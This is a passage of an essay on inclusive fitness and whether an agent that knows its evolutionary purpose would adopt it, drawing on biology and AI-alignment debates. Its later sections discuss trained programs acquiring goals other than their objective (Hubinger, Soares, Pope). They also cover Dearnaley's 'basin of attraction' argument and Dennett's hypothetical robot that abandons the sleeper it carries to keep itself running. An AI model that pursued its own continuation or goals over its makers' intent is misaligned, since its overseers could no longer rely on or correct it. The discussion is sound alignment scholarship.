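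The mistake may even raise fitness. Knight, in *Review of P. Valentine, Cultures of Multiple Fathers*, describes a study of 114 Barí women in Venezuela and their 916 pregnancies. Children with two recognized fathers were significantly more likely to reach the age of 15 than children with one. Knight calls the belief "statistically well founded", but the figures support only the view that a second father is good for a child, not that he helped to form it. The second father may have brought food, or healthier women may have had more lovers. The Aka of the Congo rainforest similarly believe that semen nourishes the fetus, and they describe frequent sex as work they do to have many children. *Why Have Sex?* suggests that this belief may be useful to people who need large families, whether or not it is true.

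So an organism can know that it reproduces, and how to do so, while misunderstanding conception. It will then make mistakes in working out its inclusive fitness. If two unrelated men are equally likely to have fathered a child, each has an expected relatedness to it of one quarter, instead of the usual one half. If the men are full brothers, the one who is not the father is an uncle, with a relatedness of one quarter, so each man's expected relatedness rises to three eighths. The higher figure helps explain why Walker and colleagues think that men may lose less by sharing paternity with close kin, but a man who believes that both of them made the child has no reason to do this calculation.

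European science took a long time to understand conception as well. Dunsworth's *Surprise! Semen Is Required* describes an experiment that helped, in which the eighteenth-century Italian priest Lazzaro Spallanzani put tiny trousers on male frogs. The eggs of the females they mated with did not develop, but eggs that he touched with the semen did. Spallanzani still did not accept that the sperm cells were responsible. In the 1870s, Oskar Hertwig watched the nucleus of a sperm join the nucleus of an egg in a sea urchin.

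### What children say animals are for

Someone can know that animals have offspring without thinking that animals are *for* having offspring. Young children are a useful test, because they ask what things are for but have learned little biology. Kelemen (1999), in *The scope of teleological thinking in preschool children*, showed 22 photographs to 16 children aged four and five and to 16 undergraduates. A puppet asked what each thing, or a part of it, was for. The experimenter had warned everybody that the puppet sometimes asked silly questions and had told them to tell him when he did.

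The children named a function for 87% of the body parts and 56% of the whole living things. Adults named one for only 34% of the whole living things. The children's most common answer for a man was "to walk around", and one child said "to make money". They said a lion was for walking, eating or going in the zoo, a baby bird was for flying, and a plant was for growing. None of the sample answers Kelemen prints mentions having young. Adults who gave plants a purpose tended to say that plants produce oxygen.

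The children might only have been listing things that animals do, so Kelemen ran a second study with 24 other children and 24 other undergraduates. Two characters, Ben and Jane, disagreed about each picture. For example, one thought that a tiger was "made for something", such as eating, walking or being seen at the zoo, and that this was why it was here. The other replied that a tiger could do these things but was not made for anything. The table shows how often participants agreed with the character who believed in a purpose.

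| | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Living things | 77% | 69% |
| Clouds and icebergs | 73% | 33% |
| Artifacts | 83% | 96% |

The adults were much more willing to give animals a purpose in this study than in the first. Kelemen suspects that some disliked denying that life has a point, and that for others the question touched on religion. The suggested purposes came from the first group of children and did not include reproduction, so this study shows how readily people accept that an animal has a purpose, but not which purpose they have in mind.

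A third study tested what children mean by "for". Kelemen told 32 children and 32 adults stories about unfamiliar objects and animals, such as a device that Ben made to stretch his clothes and that Jane used to exercise her bad back. Both age groups usually answered that the device was for stretching clothes. Even when Jane used it for her back on purpose every day, children chose that use only 39% of the time and adults only 13%. Children therefore seem to think, roughly as adults do, that a thing is for whatever it was originally meant to do.

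Slightly older children may accept reproduction as a reason for a trait if somebody suggests it. Kelemen describes an experiment by Frank Keil in which children chose whether plants or emeralds are green because it "helps there to be more of them" or because tiny parts mix to give a green colour. Second graders preferred the first explanation for plants and the second for emeralds, while kindergartners had no preference. Kelemen objects that adults use such phrases mainly about living things, so the second graders may just have recognized the wording.

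Children readily ask what an animal is for, but their first answer is something they have seen it do or something people use it for.

### From Aristotle to Hamilton

Adults reached a better answer long before anybody knew about evolution. In *On the Soul*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle says that the most natural act of a living thing is to produce another like itself. No individual can last forever, but he thinks it comes as near as it can to the eternal by reproducing, because its kind continues. He makes an exception for immature and maimed creatures, and for those he believed arose spontaneously. He reached this view by observing what animals do and how their bodies work, and not by asking how species originated, since he thought they had always existed.

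Darwin supplied the missing origin in 1859. He explained that the struggle for existence included both staying alive and leaving offspring, and that leaving offspring mattered more. Worker ants are sterile and so cannot pass on their own traits, and Darwin feared at first that they would be fatal to his theory. He solved the problem by proposing that selection can act on families, just as a breeder who finds well-marbled meat in a slaughtered ox can select for it by breeding from the ox's relatives.

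Darwin could not say how much each relative should count, because he did not know how inheritance works. In 1955 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane worked out some cases for a rare gene that makes people jump into a river to save a drowning child, at a one-in-ten risk of drowning themselves. If the child is the rescuer's own, or a brother or sister, these rescues save five copies of the gene for every copy lost. The figure is two and a half for a nephew or niece, and one and a quarter for a first cousin.

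In 1964, Hamilton published the general rule and the idea of inclusive fitness, 105 years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and some 2,300 years after Aristotle.

By watching its neighbours breed and examining a few bodies, an intelligent organism could probably conclude quite easily that creatures make more of their kind and are built to do so. To find the exact quantity, it would also need to know that parents pass on genes, how likely relatives are to share them, and that selection compares variants over many generations. Even these facts might not be enough, since Haldane and Fisher knew all of them by the early 1930s and neither found Hamilton's rule.

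## Goals that are close to reproduction but not the same

An organism that tries to work out what selection favoured in its ancestors can easily stop at a simpler answer than inclusive fitness. It may be wrong about whose success counts, settling on its own body or its whole species. It may count the wrong quantity, such as births instead of surviving young, or count over too short a time span.

### Staying alive

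Most of an animal's organs, and most of what it does in a day, keep it alive, so survival seems the obvious purpose. This is nearly right for an animal that has not yet bred, because if it dies, it leaves no offspring.

Survival and reproduction conflict as goals when breeding is dangerous. Suppose a bird that breeds every season leaves one surviving offspring each time and has a 50% chance of living to the next season, while a bird that never breeds has a 60% chance. Counting the present season, the breeder can expect to live two seasons and leave two offspring, while the other bird can expect to live two and a half seasons and leave none.

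Raising young shortens some birds' lives. *Experimentally increased brood size accelerates actuarial senescence and increases subsequent reproductive effort* describes an experiment on wild jackdaws between 2005 and 2016. The researchers moved nestlings between 544 broods, giving some parents two more chicks and others two fewer. Each bird got the same treatment every year it returned to breed. The risk of dying rose faster with age among the parents with enlarged broods.

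An organism that treats its own survival as the goal is mistaken, because its body matters to selection only through the young it produces or helps to produce. Dawkins (1979), in *Twelve Misunderstandings of Kin Selection*, suggests thinking of each relative as a machine for producing young of a certain kind. A daughter produces grandchildren, and a sister produces nieces and nephews. A mother who mates with only one male for life produces full siblings, who are as closely related to her offspring as their own young would be. Dawkins concludes that such a mother is exactly as valuable to her offspring, in terms of their fitness, as they are to themselves. An animal that always put its own life first would therefore undervalue its mother's.

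### The good of the species

An organism that notices that individuals die while its species continues may decide that it exists for the good of the species. This too is usually harmless, since an animal that avoids disease and raises healthy young benefits both its species and its own genes. Biologists used to reason the same way. They thought that birds in dangerous places laid more eggs because the species needed the extra eggs to survive, according to *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* (Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder, 2016).

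In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed how selection might produce behaviour that benefits a group. Animals that breed as fast as they can may use up their food and die out. Groups whose members limit their breeding are less likely to go extinct, so over time they should replace the others. Limited breeding would then spread, even though it leaves each animal with fewer offspring.

George Williams and other biologists replied that restraint would disappear within each group first. Suppose restrained parents raise two young, unrestrained parents raise three, and the young take after their parents. If one animal in a thousand is unrestrained at the start, unrestrained animals become the majority after about 17 generations. Sinervo (1997), in *Levels of Selection*, adds that groups die out much more slowly than individuals reproduce, so the extinction of unrestrained groups would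 rarely come in time to preserve restraint. Williams also proposed assuming the simplest form of natural selection unless the evidence clearly shows that it is not enough.

Michael Wade then tested whether selection among groups could work at all. In *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (1976), he kept separate populations of the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum* and selected among them every 37 days by number of adults. In one treatment he bred the next set of populations from the largest ones, and in another from the smallest. In a control series he did not select among populations, so that he could see what selection among individuals did by itself. The selected populations responded within three or four generations, and at times they differed from the controls by more than 200%. The controls shrank from over 200 adults to about 50, apparently because of selection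 among individuals. Selection among groups could change population size in either direction.

In *Multilevel selection*, Goodnight (2005) lists a dozen such laboratory studies on beetles, plants, rats, chickens and microbes, all of which found a significant response. He gives two reasons why the responses were larger than older models had predicted. Those models assumed that survivors from all the groups mixed in each generation, whereas Wade kept the groups apart, so differences between them could build up. The models also left out how animals affect one another. Goodnight also selected communities of two beetle species for population size, then replaced one species with an unselected strain. The difference in population size disappeared, so it must have depended on how the two selected strains interacted.

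These experiments show that group selection can be powerful when an experimenter applies it regularly and strongly, but not that wild animals restrain their breeding. Goodnight himself calls Wynne-Edwards's explanation of population size a dismal failure. Selection for small groups also does not have to produce restraint. Eliezer Yudkowsky has pointed out that insects selected for low numbers achieved them through cannibalism. A reader's reply, *Are we really still beating up on group selectionism here, Eliezer?*, objects that the method does not matter as long as the population stays small enough to spare its prey. That is a fair defence of group selection, but an insect that concluded from it that insects should have fewer young would still be wrong about what had been selected.

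Sinervo describes a likely case of group selection in nature. Male mice with one copy of a gene variant called *t* pass it on in 85–95% of their sperm, but males with two copies are sterile. Richard Lewontin calculated that the variant should reach a frequency of 0.70, but the observed frequency was 0.36. Mice live in small groups, usually with two males, and if both are sterile, the group dies out along with its copies of *t*.

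Even if such cases were common, the good of the species would still be the wrong answer. Prosocial World's *Why Is Everyone Still So Muddled About Selfish Genes* points out that a species usually consists of many groups. Selection among groups favours those that replace other groups of the same species, which may not benefit the species as a whole.

### The number of births

Every descendant begins with a birth, and births are easy to count. An intelligent bird might also learn from its neighbours that more is better. Winder, Simons and Burke (2025), in *No evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and survival*, combined the results of many bird studies and found that parents that naturally laid more eggs were also more likely to survive. In experiments that added chicks to a nest, the parents were less likely to survive. The results probably differ because birds in good condition can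 both lay more eggs and live longer, so a bird that copied them without being in good condition would not get the same benefit.

The cost to the young can be larger than the cost to the parents. Suppose a mother has *n* young in a season, and each survives with probability 1 − 0.1*n*, because they share a limited amount of food. The expected number of survivors is *n*(1 − 0.1*n*):

| Births | Chance that each survives | Expected survivors |
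|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 4 | 60% | 2.4 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 6 | 40% | 2.4 |
| 7 | 30% | 2.1 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.9 |

A mother who wants as many births as possible also gets more surviving young, up to five births. After that, each extra birth reduces the number that survive, and nine births leave no more surviving young than one.

The ornithologist David Lack argued that the size of a bird's clutch matches the largest number of young that the parents can, on average, feed. He rejected the view that clutch size serves the species. *A genetic tool to manipulate litter size* defines the "Lack clutch" as the one that fledges the most young, which would be five in the table. Lack tested his idea by moving newly hatched chicks between nests. If he was right, broods of the natural size should produce more survivors than enlarged or reduced ones.

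Some experiments have supported Lack's prediction, but in others enlarged broods did better. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder explain that kestrels with enlarged broods raised more surviving young that season, but were less likely to live to breed again and had lower lifetime fitness. Lack was right to count surviving young instead of eggs, but a single season was too short a period to count them over.

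Suppose that, in the births example, each birth also lowers the mother's chance of living to the next season, so that her chance is 75% minus 5 percentage points per birth. With five births a season, she has a 50% chance, so she can expect two seasons and 5 surviving offspring in all. With four births, she has a 55% chance and can expect about 2.2 seasons and 5.3 survivors. Four births a season is now better than five, although five still produces the most survivors in any one season.

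Counting only the next generation is also a mistake, because it covers too short a time span. In the earlier example of good and bad years, the type with more expected offspring almost always lost in the long run.

### Shared DNA

An organism that has learned some genetics may decide that its purpose is to help whatever shares its DNA. This sounds close to Hamilton's rule, and it correctly ranks a brother above a cousin. It goes wrong when the organism measures sharing by the total proportion of DNA that two individuals have in common.

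Suppose an act leaves the helper with 1 fewer offspring and the recipient with 1.5 more. For a full sibling, Hamilton's rule gives 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, which is less than 1, so the act is selected against. But any two people share about 99.9% of their DNA. Someone who used that figure as the relatedness would get 0.999 × 1.5, or about 1.5, and would conclude that the same sacrifice was worth making for any stranger.

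The anthropologist Sherwood Washburn made a similar argument against sociobiology in 1978, with a figure of over 99%. Dawkins agrees that members of a species share most of their genes, but relatedness measures something else. If *p* is how common a gene variant is in the population, and *P* is the chance that a gene copy taken from the recipient is that variant, the relatedness is:

*r* = (*P* − *p*)/(1 − *p*)

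For a variant with a frequency of 99.9%, a carrier's full sibling has *P* = 0.9995, so *r* is (0.9995 − 0.999)/(1 − 0.999), or one half. For a stranger, *P* is 0.999 and *r* is zero. Subtracting the frequency matters because a variant spreads only if it does better than rival variants, and help given to random strangers benefits those rivals just as much.

Suppose each animal would leave two offspring if nobody helped, and 999 animals in 1,000 help strangers at the rates above. Each animal gains about 1.5 offspring from the help it receives, and each helper loses 1 by helping, so a helper leaves about 2.5 and the single non-helper about 3.5. Helpers leave more offspring than they would if nobody helped, but non-helpers will still become more common because they leave even more.

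Dawkins compares animals that help everyone with animals that help only close kin. When nearly all animals help everyone, a rare gene variant for helping only kin spreads, because the help it causes goes disproportionately to other carriers. A rare variant for helping everyone does not spread among animals that help only kin, because most of the help it causes goes to animals without it. Helping only kin is therefore favored whichever variant is common at the start.

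Dawkins also considers a subtler version of the mistake. Once every animal has the gene for helping siblings, helping a stranger would benefit copies of that gene just as much as helping a sibling. He answers that genes give animals simple rules, such as feeding whatever squawks in the nest, and that these rules do not change when a gene becomes universal. An intelligent organism could correctly conclude that helping strangers benefits the gene equally, and change its behaviour. But if the readiness to act on that conclusion were heritable, natural selection would favour a preference for siblings over it, for the reasons above.

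Even identical genes are not enough for self-sacrifice to evolve. Some all-female lizards descend from a single mother and have the same genes, but Dawkins does not expect them to make sacrifices for one another, because there were no rival variants for selection to act on. In the aphid *Colophina clematis*, some females are soldiers that never breed and instead attack large insects, apparently to protect their identical sisters. These aphids also have sexual generations, which shuffle genes between clones, so some clones have a gene for producing soldiers and others do not. Clones with soldiers can then do better than clones without them.

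Birch and Okasha (2015) note that biologists now use relatedness, *r*, to cover any relevant genetic similarity, whether or not it comes from shared ancestry. A gene for helping can therefore spread through help given to strangers if they are more likely than average to carry it, but a high proportion of shared DNA does not show that they are.

### Names, cultures and frozen DNA

People may mistake passing on a family name for reproduction because a name can outlast its owner by centuries. Where children take their father's name, it also follows descent, along with the Y chromosome that fathers pass to their sons. But a man may have six grandchildren through his daughters and nobody to carry on his name, while another may keep his name going by adopting an heir and have no descendants. Passing on a culture is not reproduction either. Teaching useful skills to one's children may help them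 raise more young, but teaching strangers may spread only the skills.

A million copies of a man's DNA stored in a freezer contribute nothing to his fitness if nobody will ever use them, however long they last. He might defend the plan with Dawkins's phrase "DNA survival", but he is counting copies that exist and ignoring whether they lead to further generations. Dawkins corrects a similar mistake by writers who thought sterile worker insects spread their genes by feeding other sterile workers. Sharing genes with the recipient is useless, he replies, unless the help eventually reaches an individual that reproduces. A frozen embryo with a 20% chance of being born does contribute to its parents' fitness, because it may lead to further generations.

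### Weak and strong pursuit

How much a mistaken goal costs depends on how hard the organism pursues it. In the table of births, the expected number of survivors can also be written as:

2.5 − 0.1(*n* − 5)²

One birth too many reduces the number of survivors by 0.1, and four too many reduce it by 1.6, sixteen times as much. A mother who likes having babies but also wants sleep, food and time for the young she already has may stop at six births and lose 4% of the survivors she could have had. A mother who wants only births, and can have nine, loses 64%.

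Small errors in brood size seem to make little difference to the fitness of real birds. In the experiments that Winder and colleagues analysed, each extra chick lowered a parent's odds of surviving the year by about 5%, though this estimate was uncertain. For a bird with a 50% chance of survival, the chance would fall to about 48.7%. When they projected the effect over a lifetime, fitness hardly changed across the range of brood sizes normal for a species, and clearly fell only beyond that range. The projection covers only the parents' survival, so it may miss harm to the chicks.

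Strong selection on a nearly right measure can work against a breeder's goal. Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* describes William Muir's attempt to raise egg production among caged hens. When he bred from the best layer in each cage, production fell, because the best layers were aggressive hens that kept the others from laying. After six generations, their descendants were plucking and killing one another. When he instead bred from all the hens in the most productive cages, production rose by 160% over six generations. A hen's own output was a reasonable sign of her value to the flock until Muir selected for it so strongly. The hens themselves did not have a mistaken goal, but the measure failed in the same way as the number of births does.

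*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (So8res, 2022) gives a general reason to expect that a goal close to reproduction will lead to different choices. The best option by a given standard is often an extreme one, and ideas that agree in ordinary cases tend to disagree at the extremes. The commenter TurnTrout thinks the argument proves too much. He imagines a copy of himself that differs only in valuing coffee at $40 a month, and doubts that the two would end up in serious conflict if both pursued their goals as hard as they could.

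The births example suggests that each is right about a different kind of error. Suppose a mother wants surviving young but thinks that each birth lowers every chick's chance of survival by 9 percentage points, when the true figure is 10. She calculates that six births give 2.76 survivors and five give 2.75, so she has six. However hard she pursues her goal, she loses only 0.1 survivors, because she still stops when she expects another birth to reduce the number of survivors. A mother who counts births ignores the chicks' survival, so trying harder leaves her with fewer survivors.

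### Is there an exact target to miss?

All this assumes there is a right answer for the organism to get wrong. So8res considers the objection that natural selection wants nothing, so nobody can say whether it "wanted" people to have many descendants or many copies of their genomes, and he accepts that the question has no answer. TurnTrout argues more precisely that copying one's genome and copying the information in it always went together in the past, so the history of selection fits both descriptions of what it favoured. If somebody's children could live on as computer programs, with no DNA, that history would not settle whether they counted.

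Biologists do not agree on an exact measure of fitness either, but many of these mistakes can be identified without one, by asking whether a heritable tendency to pursue the goal would have spread in competition with other variants in the conditions where the organism's ancestors lived. This comparison does not require selection to have had a target.

| Goal | Error | Would the tendency have lost to its rivals? |
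|---|---|---|
| Staying alive | Unit | Yes, if it meant neither breeding nor helping relatives |
| The good of the species | Unit | Yes, if it meant having fewer surviving young for the sake of non-relatives |
| A family name | Unit | Yes, if it came at the expense of descendants |
| A culture | Unit | Yes, unless teaching also helped relatives or brought help in return |
| As many births as possible | Quantity | Yes, well beyond the best number |
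| Total shared DNA | Quantity | Yes, if it meant costly help for random strangers |
| Stored DNA that nobody uses | Quantity | Yes, if storing it used up resources for raising young |
| Surviving young in one season | Time span | Yes, if it cost more young in later seasons |

The objection does rule out some supposed errors. If having four, five or six births makes almost no difference to long-run fitness, an organism that aims for six has made no mistake that selection could have acted on. A teacher with many followers but no children fails on Hamilton's measure but succeeds on van Hateren's wider one, and the computer children have no ancestral counterpart. But nine births instead of five would have done worse on any measure that counts surviving descendants.

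## Why knowing the purpose need not mean wanting it

A right answer about its purpose raises an organism's fitness, and a wrong one lowers it, only if the organism acts on the answer. To do so, the organism has to be in three different states. It has to be able to think about having descendants, or about whatever it has put in their place. It has to believe that this is what it is for. And the thought has to make it want the outcome and try to bring it about.

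An organism can be in some of these states without the others:

| | Can think about having descendants | Believes it is for having them | Wants them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newly hatched cuckoo | No | No | No |
| A couple who long for children and have never heard of natural selection | Yes | No | Yes |
| A biologist who thinks selection shaped her to reproduce and who would rather not | Yes | Yes | No |

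Soon after hatching, a cuckoo chick rolls any other eggs out of the nest, so that its foster parents have no other chicks to feed. This helps it survive and reproduce, but the chick almost certainly doesn't know why it does this.

People can also want something only as a means, whereas to adopt a purpose is to want it for its own sake. A king may want a son because an heir would secure his throne, and lose interest if an alliance would secure it better.

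### A robot that finds its own plans

In 1987 the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked his readers to imagine wanting to see the twenty-fifth century. The only way to live that long is to lie unconscious in a refrigerated capsule until 2401, and something has to protect and power the capsule. A building could do this, but it could not move if someone decided to put a road through the site. A giant robot carrying the capsule could look for energy and escape danger. Since the sleeper cannot steer it, the robot has to make its own plans. It will meet robots carrying other sleepers, and will have to decide when to compete with them and when to form alliances. Some of its projects may take a century, and some may turn out badly for the sleeper. Another robot might even persuade it to give up its mission for a different one.

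Suppose the engineer could not foresee every danger, and so gave the robot a strong aversion to damage and to running out of power. These aversions usually keep the sleeper safe too. In 2250 the robot finds its own plans and learns that its purpose is to protect the sleeper. If it wants only to keep running, and the capsule takes a third of its power, it has a reason to leave the capsule behind. A robot that wanted the sleeper to live would use the same plans to protect the capsule better. Both robots understand their purpose correctly, but they use that knowledge differently because they already wanted different things.

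In another of Dennett's examples, a device's purpose changes while its mechanism stays the same. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboa coins of 1966 to 1984 from the same metal blanks as US quarters, and standard vending machines cannot tell the two apart. If a Panamanian drinks company chooses an American coin detector because it will accept quarter-balboas, then accepting them becomes the detector's purpose, and a US quarter counts as a fake. If the detector could think and found out about its move to Panama, it would learn something true about itself, but that knowledge would not change which coins it accepted.

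Dennett's main conclusion is that people are in the robot's position. Following Dawkins, he describes organisms as survival machines that exist because they preserved genes. People can nevertheless learn to ignore that goal and choose a highest good of their own, using the intelligence their genes gave them. Dennett acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because natural selection does not plan ahead as an engineer does. The two cases also differ morally. A robot that abandons its capsule kills somebody who was relying on it, but a person who has no children does not let her genes down, because genes do not want anything.

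The psychologist Keith Stanovich developed the comparison in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004). He argues that genes control some behaviour on a short leash, through reflexes and fixed responses, and some on a long leash, through general goals and the intelligence to pursue them. The long leash is similar to how engineers let a Mars rover steer itself because radio signals from Earth take minutes to arrive. An organism on a long leash can pursue its goals in ways that don't benefit its genes, as people do when they have sex with contraception. Stanovich thinks people should put their own interests ahead of their genes' interests when the two conflict.

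It is hard to say which goals are a person's own, because selection also produced the desires that would lead her to rebel against her genes. Stanovich wants people to examine each goal in the light of their other goals, rather than look for desires that owe nothing to the genes. He compares this to rebuilding a boat at sea, where the sailors must stand on some planks while they replace others. On this view, a desire can belong to a person even though selection produced it, and learning where it came from does not settle whether she should keep it. A man who discovers that he loves his daughter because such love spread his ancestors' genes has no obvious reason to love her less or to start wanting to spread his genes.

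### Goals and pictures of the world

Evan Hubinger and colleagues drew a distinction in 2019 that helps explain what happens inside such an agent. They were writing about machine learning, in which training repeatedly changes a program to score better on an objective, and may produce a program with its own goal. The program can internalize the objective, so that information about the objective shapes its goal, or model the objective, so that the information becomes part of its picture of the world. If it models the objective, its goal may stay the same.

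A program that only models the objective may still act on it. It may serve the objective as a way to achieve another goal, like the king who wants an heir. Or its goal may refer to the model, like the goal of an employee who wants to do whatever her employer wants. When she learns more about her employer's wishes, she doesn't need a new goal to act on them, because following those wishes is already her goal.

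Newly hatched ducklings have something like a pointer. A duckling inherits a readiness to follow the first large moving thing it sees, and it learns from experience what that is, usually its mother. Selection could in principle have given people a similar readiness to want whatever had made their ancestors successful, and they could then have learned from biology what that was. Most people seem to have no such readiness. They can model inclusive fitness, but they have not internalized it, and their goals do not point to it.

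### Whether the idea of fitness came too late

Nate Soares thinks one should expect this of intelligent agents in general. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he points out that apes eat because they are hungry and mate because it feels good, and cannot reason about fitness. Humans can, but they did not begin to eat and mate for that reason. They invented condoms, and they would resist anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of food and told them to calculate fitness instead. They are also not tempted to rewire their brains so that they eat only as much as reproduction requires. He observes that clever people are often eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to replace their other desires with a desire for fitness.

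According to Soares, an intelligent organism can know its purpose without wanting it because beliefs and goals are under different pressures. Someone who adds incorrectly will run into trouble with apples, coins and sheep, and the same correction will help with all three. Many different experiences therefore push an intelligent agent towards the same ways of thinking. No comparable pressure pushes it towards one goal, because a person who lives for music and a person who lives for grandchildren can have the same accurate beliefs. Being able to learn what others want doesn't create that pressure either. Chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but Soares sees no reason to think that chimpanzees with enhanced intelligence would be more likely than enhanced squirrels to get rid of their hunger once they understood fitness.

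His evidence comes only from humans, most of whom have never heard of inclusive fitness. In a later essay, he separates out the weaker claim that people do not literally maximize their fitness and regularly trade it off against other things they value. He hopes nobody will dispute this claim, and it is much easier to defend, but it leaves open whether knowing about fitness gives some people a moderately strong new motive.

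Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, replied in 2023 that the human case has a special explanation. Selection changes genes, which build a brain that learns and influence which experiences it finds rewarding, but each person has to learn concepts afresh. Since no ancestor had the concept of inclusive fitness, no gene could spread by making people who had the concept care about it. It would be an enormous coincidence if the rewards that led people to value food and children also led them to value fitness as soon as a biologist explained it. Pope compares instilling that value through selection to landing a plane at a particular airport by only shaping its fuselage before take-off, without knowing where the airport is.

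According to Pope, a modern person who uses contraception has not abandoned an ancestral goal, because her ancestors never wanted fitness either. Her brain has the same kind of reward system as theirs, but it learned from different experiences.

One critic objected that people have long known about grandchildren, and that the number of one's grandchildren is a much better guide to fitness than a full stomach or an orgasm. If selection needed only a concept to attach a motive to, he argued, it should have produced a powerful desire for as many grandchildren as possible. When he looked for this desire in himself, he found it somewhat pleasant to imagine two grandchildren rather than none, but unpleasant to imagine a hundred. His wish to read books influenced how he spent his days far more than any wish for grandchildren did.

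Selection has probably had time to strengthen the desire for grandchildren, but it has not had time to make people care about inclusive fitness. Suppose people have been able to think about grandchildren for 50,000 years, or about 2,000 generations of 25 years. A gene variant that strengthened the desire for them and gave its carriers 1% more offspring would spread from one person in a thousand to half the population in about 700 generations, or some 17,000 years. Hamilton published the idea of inclusive fitness in 1964, only about two and a half generations ago. In that time, even a variant that made people care about inclusive fitness and gave them 10% more offspring would have spread only from 1 person in 1,000 to about 1.27 in 1,000.

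Defenders of Pope's explanation can answer that having a concept of an outcome is necessary but not sufficient for selection to strengthen the desire for it. People must also sometimes want the outcome, plan for it, and carry out those plans, and the plans must work better than following older drives. There must also be genetic differences that make the desire stronger or weaker. The critic suggested several reasons why one of these conditions might fail for grandchildren. Planning takes time and effort, and early humans may not have been able to plan decades ahead. Selection can only modify existing brains, and perhaps no small genetic change would strengthen this desire without changing anything else.

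Samuelson and Swinkels's model makes it more plausible that plans would fail, since people often misjudge which foods and friendships will lead to grandchildren. But the model also implies that people should have some desire for descendants alongside the older drives, which fits the critic's mild pleasure at the thought of two grandchildren. So the missing concept is a good explanation of why people have no built-in desire for inclusive fitness, but not of why their desire for grandchildren is so weak.

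Pope and Soares agree that when humans finally understood fitness, that did not by itself make them want it. They disagree mainly about AI systems, whose training can continue after the systems have learned what their makers want.

### Dearnaley's argument that an AI could correct itself

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, argues that knowing one's purpose can nevertheless change what one wants, provided one's goals are already close enough to it. He first set this out in *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction* (2024). In his view, an AI system that starts with roughly the goals its makers intended would work out that it ought to have exactly those goals, and change accordingly. The title likens this to a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl if it starts inside the rim.

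Dearnaley argues that things have purposes only because of evolution. Fur is for keeping an animal warm, because animals with good fur left more descendants. Plate tectonics raises mountains, but that is not its purpose. Things that animals make get their purpose from the maker. A beaver's dam has no genes or offspring of its own. According to *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (2025), evolution shapes the dam for the beaver's benefit. If the dam has a hole, the hole ought to be mended. Dearnaley regards an AI system as a made thing in the same sense, however intelligent it is.

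His argument needs six premises:

1. An organism's purpose is its own fitness, and a made thing's purpose comes from its maker.
2. An AI system is made and did not evolve.
3. Its makers are fallible and new to the work, so the goals it has probably differ from the goals they meant to give it.
4. Where the two differ, its goals are faulty and ought to be corrected.
5. The system is willing to revise its own goals.
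6. It cares enough about its makers' wishes to let them guide the revision.

The second premise holds for AI systems as people now build them. Dearnaley explains that natural selection requires agents that make nearly exact copies of themselves, with random errors that their descendants cannot undo. But factories build machines, and engineers change the designs deliberately and can undo the changes. The self-copying robots that van Hateren warned about would be an exception. The third premise is hard to dispute.

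Dearnaley also asked GPT-4, then a leading language model, whether people would want an AI with unintended goals to correct those goals. It answered yes and listed ways to do so, which suggested to him that it was already inside the basin. A commenter replied that knowing what people want is different from wanting it. GPT-4's answer is evidence that it could represent its makers' wishes, and perhaps that it would accept them as its purpose, but an agent with no interest in those wishes could give the same answer.

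### From "is" to "ought"

The fourth premise moves from a fact about how something came to exist to a claim about what ought to happen. In 1740 David Hume remarked that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining how the second can follow from the first. *2.5. Evolution and Ethics* (2024) restates the problem in terms of agents. However much an agent knows about the possible states of the world and how its actions would change them, it cannot rank those states from better to worse by that knowledge alone.

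Dearnaley looks for where the ranking enters. Physics and chemistry contain no goals, while psychology is full of them, so he concludes that goals must first appear in biology. Evolution produced organisms that keep their temperature steady, look for food and defend their young. In social species it also produced a sense of fairness, because members who treat others unfairly meet with hostility. This is a reasonable account of how creatures with preferences came to exist. It does not show that their preferences are the right ones, and Dearnaley says openly that he has left this out. He sets aside the sense of "ought" that carries moral authority and keeps the one an engineer uses in saying that a bridge ought to have a certain kind of beam.

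But the engineer's "ought" depends on a goal. The bridge ought to have that beam if people want it to stay up. A saboteur can agree that the bridge needs the beam to stay up and still leave it out. Similarly, an AI system's goals ought to change if the aim is for it to do what its makers intended. The makers have that aim, so the conclusion gives them a reason to change the system. It gives the system a reason to change only if the system shares the aim, and the sixth premise assumes that it does.

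The same reasoning, applied to people, leads to a conclusion that very few would accept. If a human being's purpose is her own fitness, and whatever departs from its purpose ought to be corrected, then a woman who chooses to have no children is faulty and ought to be repaired. An AI system's makers do want something from it, whereas natural selection never wanted anything from her. But then the case for correcting the system rests on its makers' wishes, and an evolutionary definition of purpose adds nothing to it.

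The definition also fits some ordinary tools poorly. In *2.5. Evolution and Ethics*, Dearnaley writes that a constructed agent's purpose is to maximize its creators' evolutionary fitness. But a contraceptive pill's purpose is to prevent pregnancy because its makers and users want it to, even when this lowers their fitness. An AI system that took its makers' fitness as its goal might try to talk them out of using the pill. In *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction*, Dearnaley describes the target as what the makers want, and this version of the first premise avoids the problem.

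Some philosophers think that facts about a species can show how its members ought to be. Philippa Foot, in *Natural Goodness* (2001), argued that an oak ought to have deep roots and that a wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't join the hunt is defective, because of how oaks and wolves live. She thought that judgements about human virtues and vices have the same structure. She called the inability to reproduce a defect in a human being, but denied that choosing childlessness or even celibacy is one. She held that what is good for a human being differs from what is good for a plant or another animal, and that the demands of a person's work, for example, may be a good reason not to have a family. Foot also distinguished her judgements about how a species lives from claims about what selection favoured in its past.

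So even a philosopher who thinks biology lets us derive an "ought" from an "is" need not conclude that there is a duty to reproduce. Other products of selection also count against such a duty. Selection may have favoured male gorillas that killed their rivals' infants, but a gorilla that learned to reason would not thereby discover that he ought to kill them.

### Whether an agent would revise its own goals

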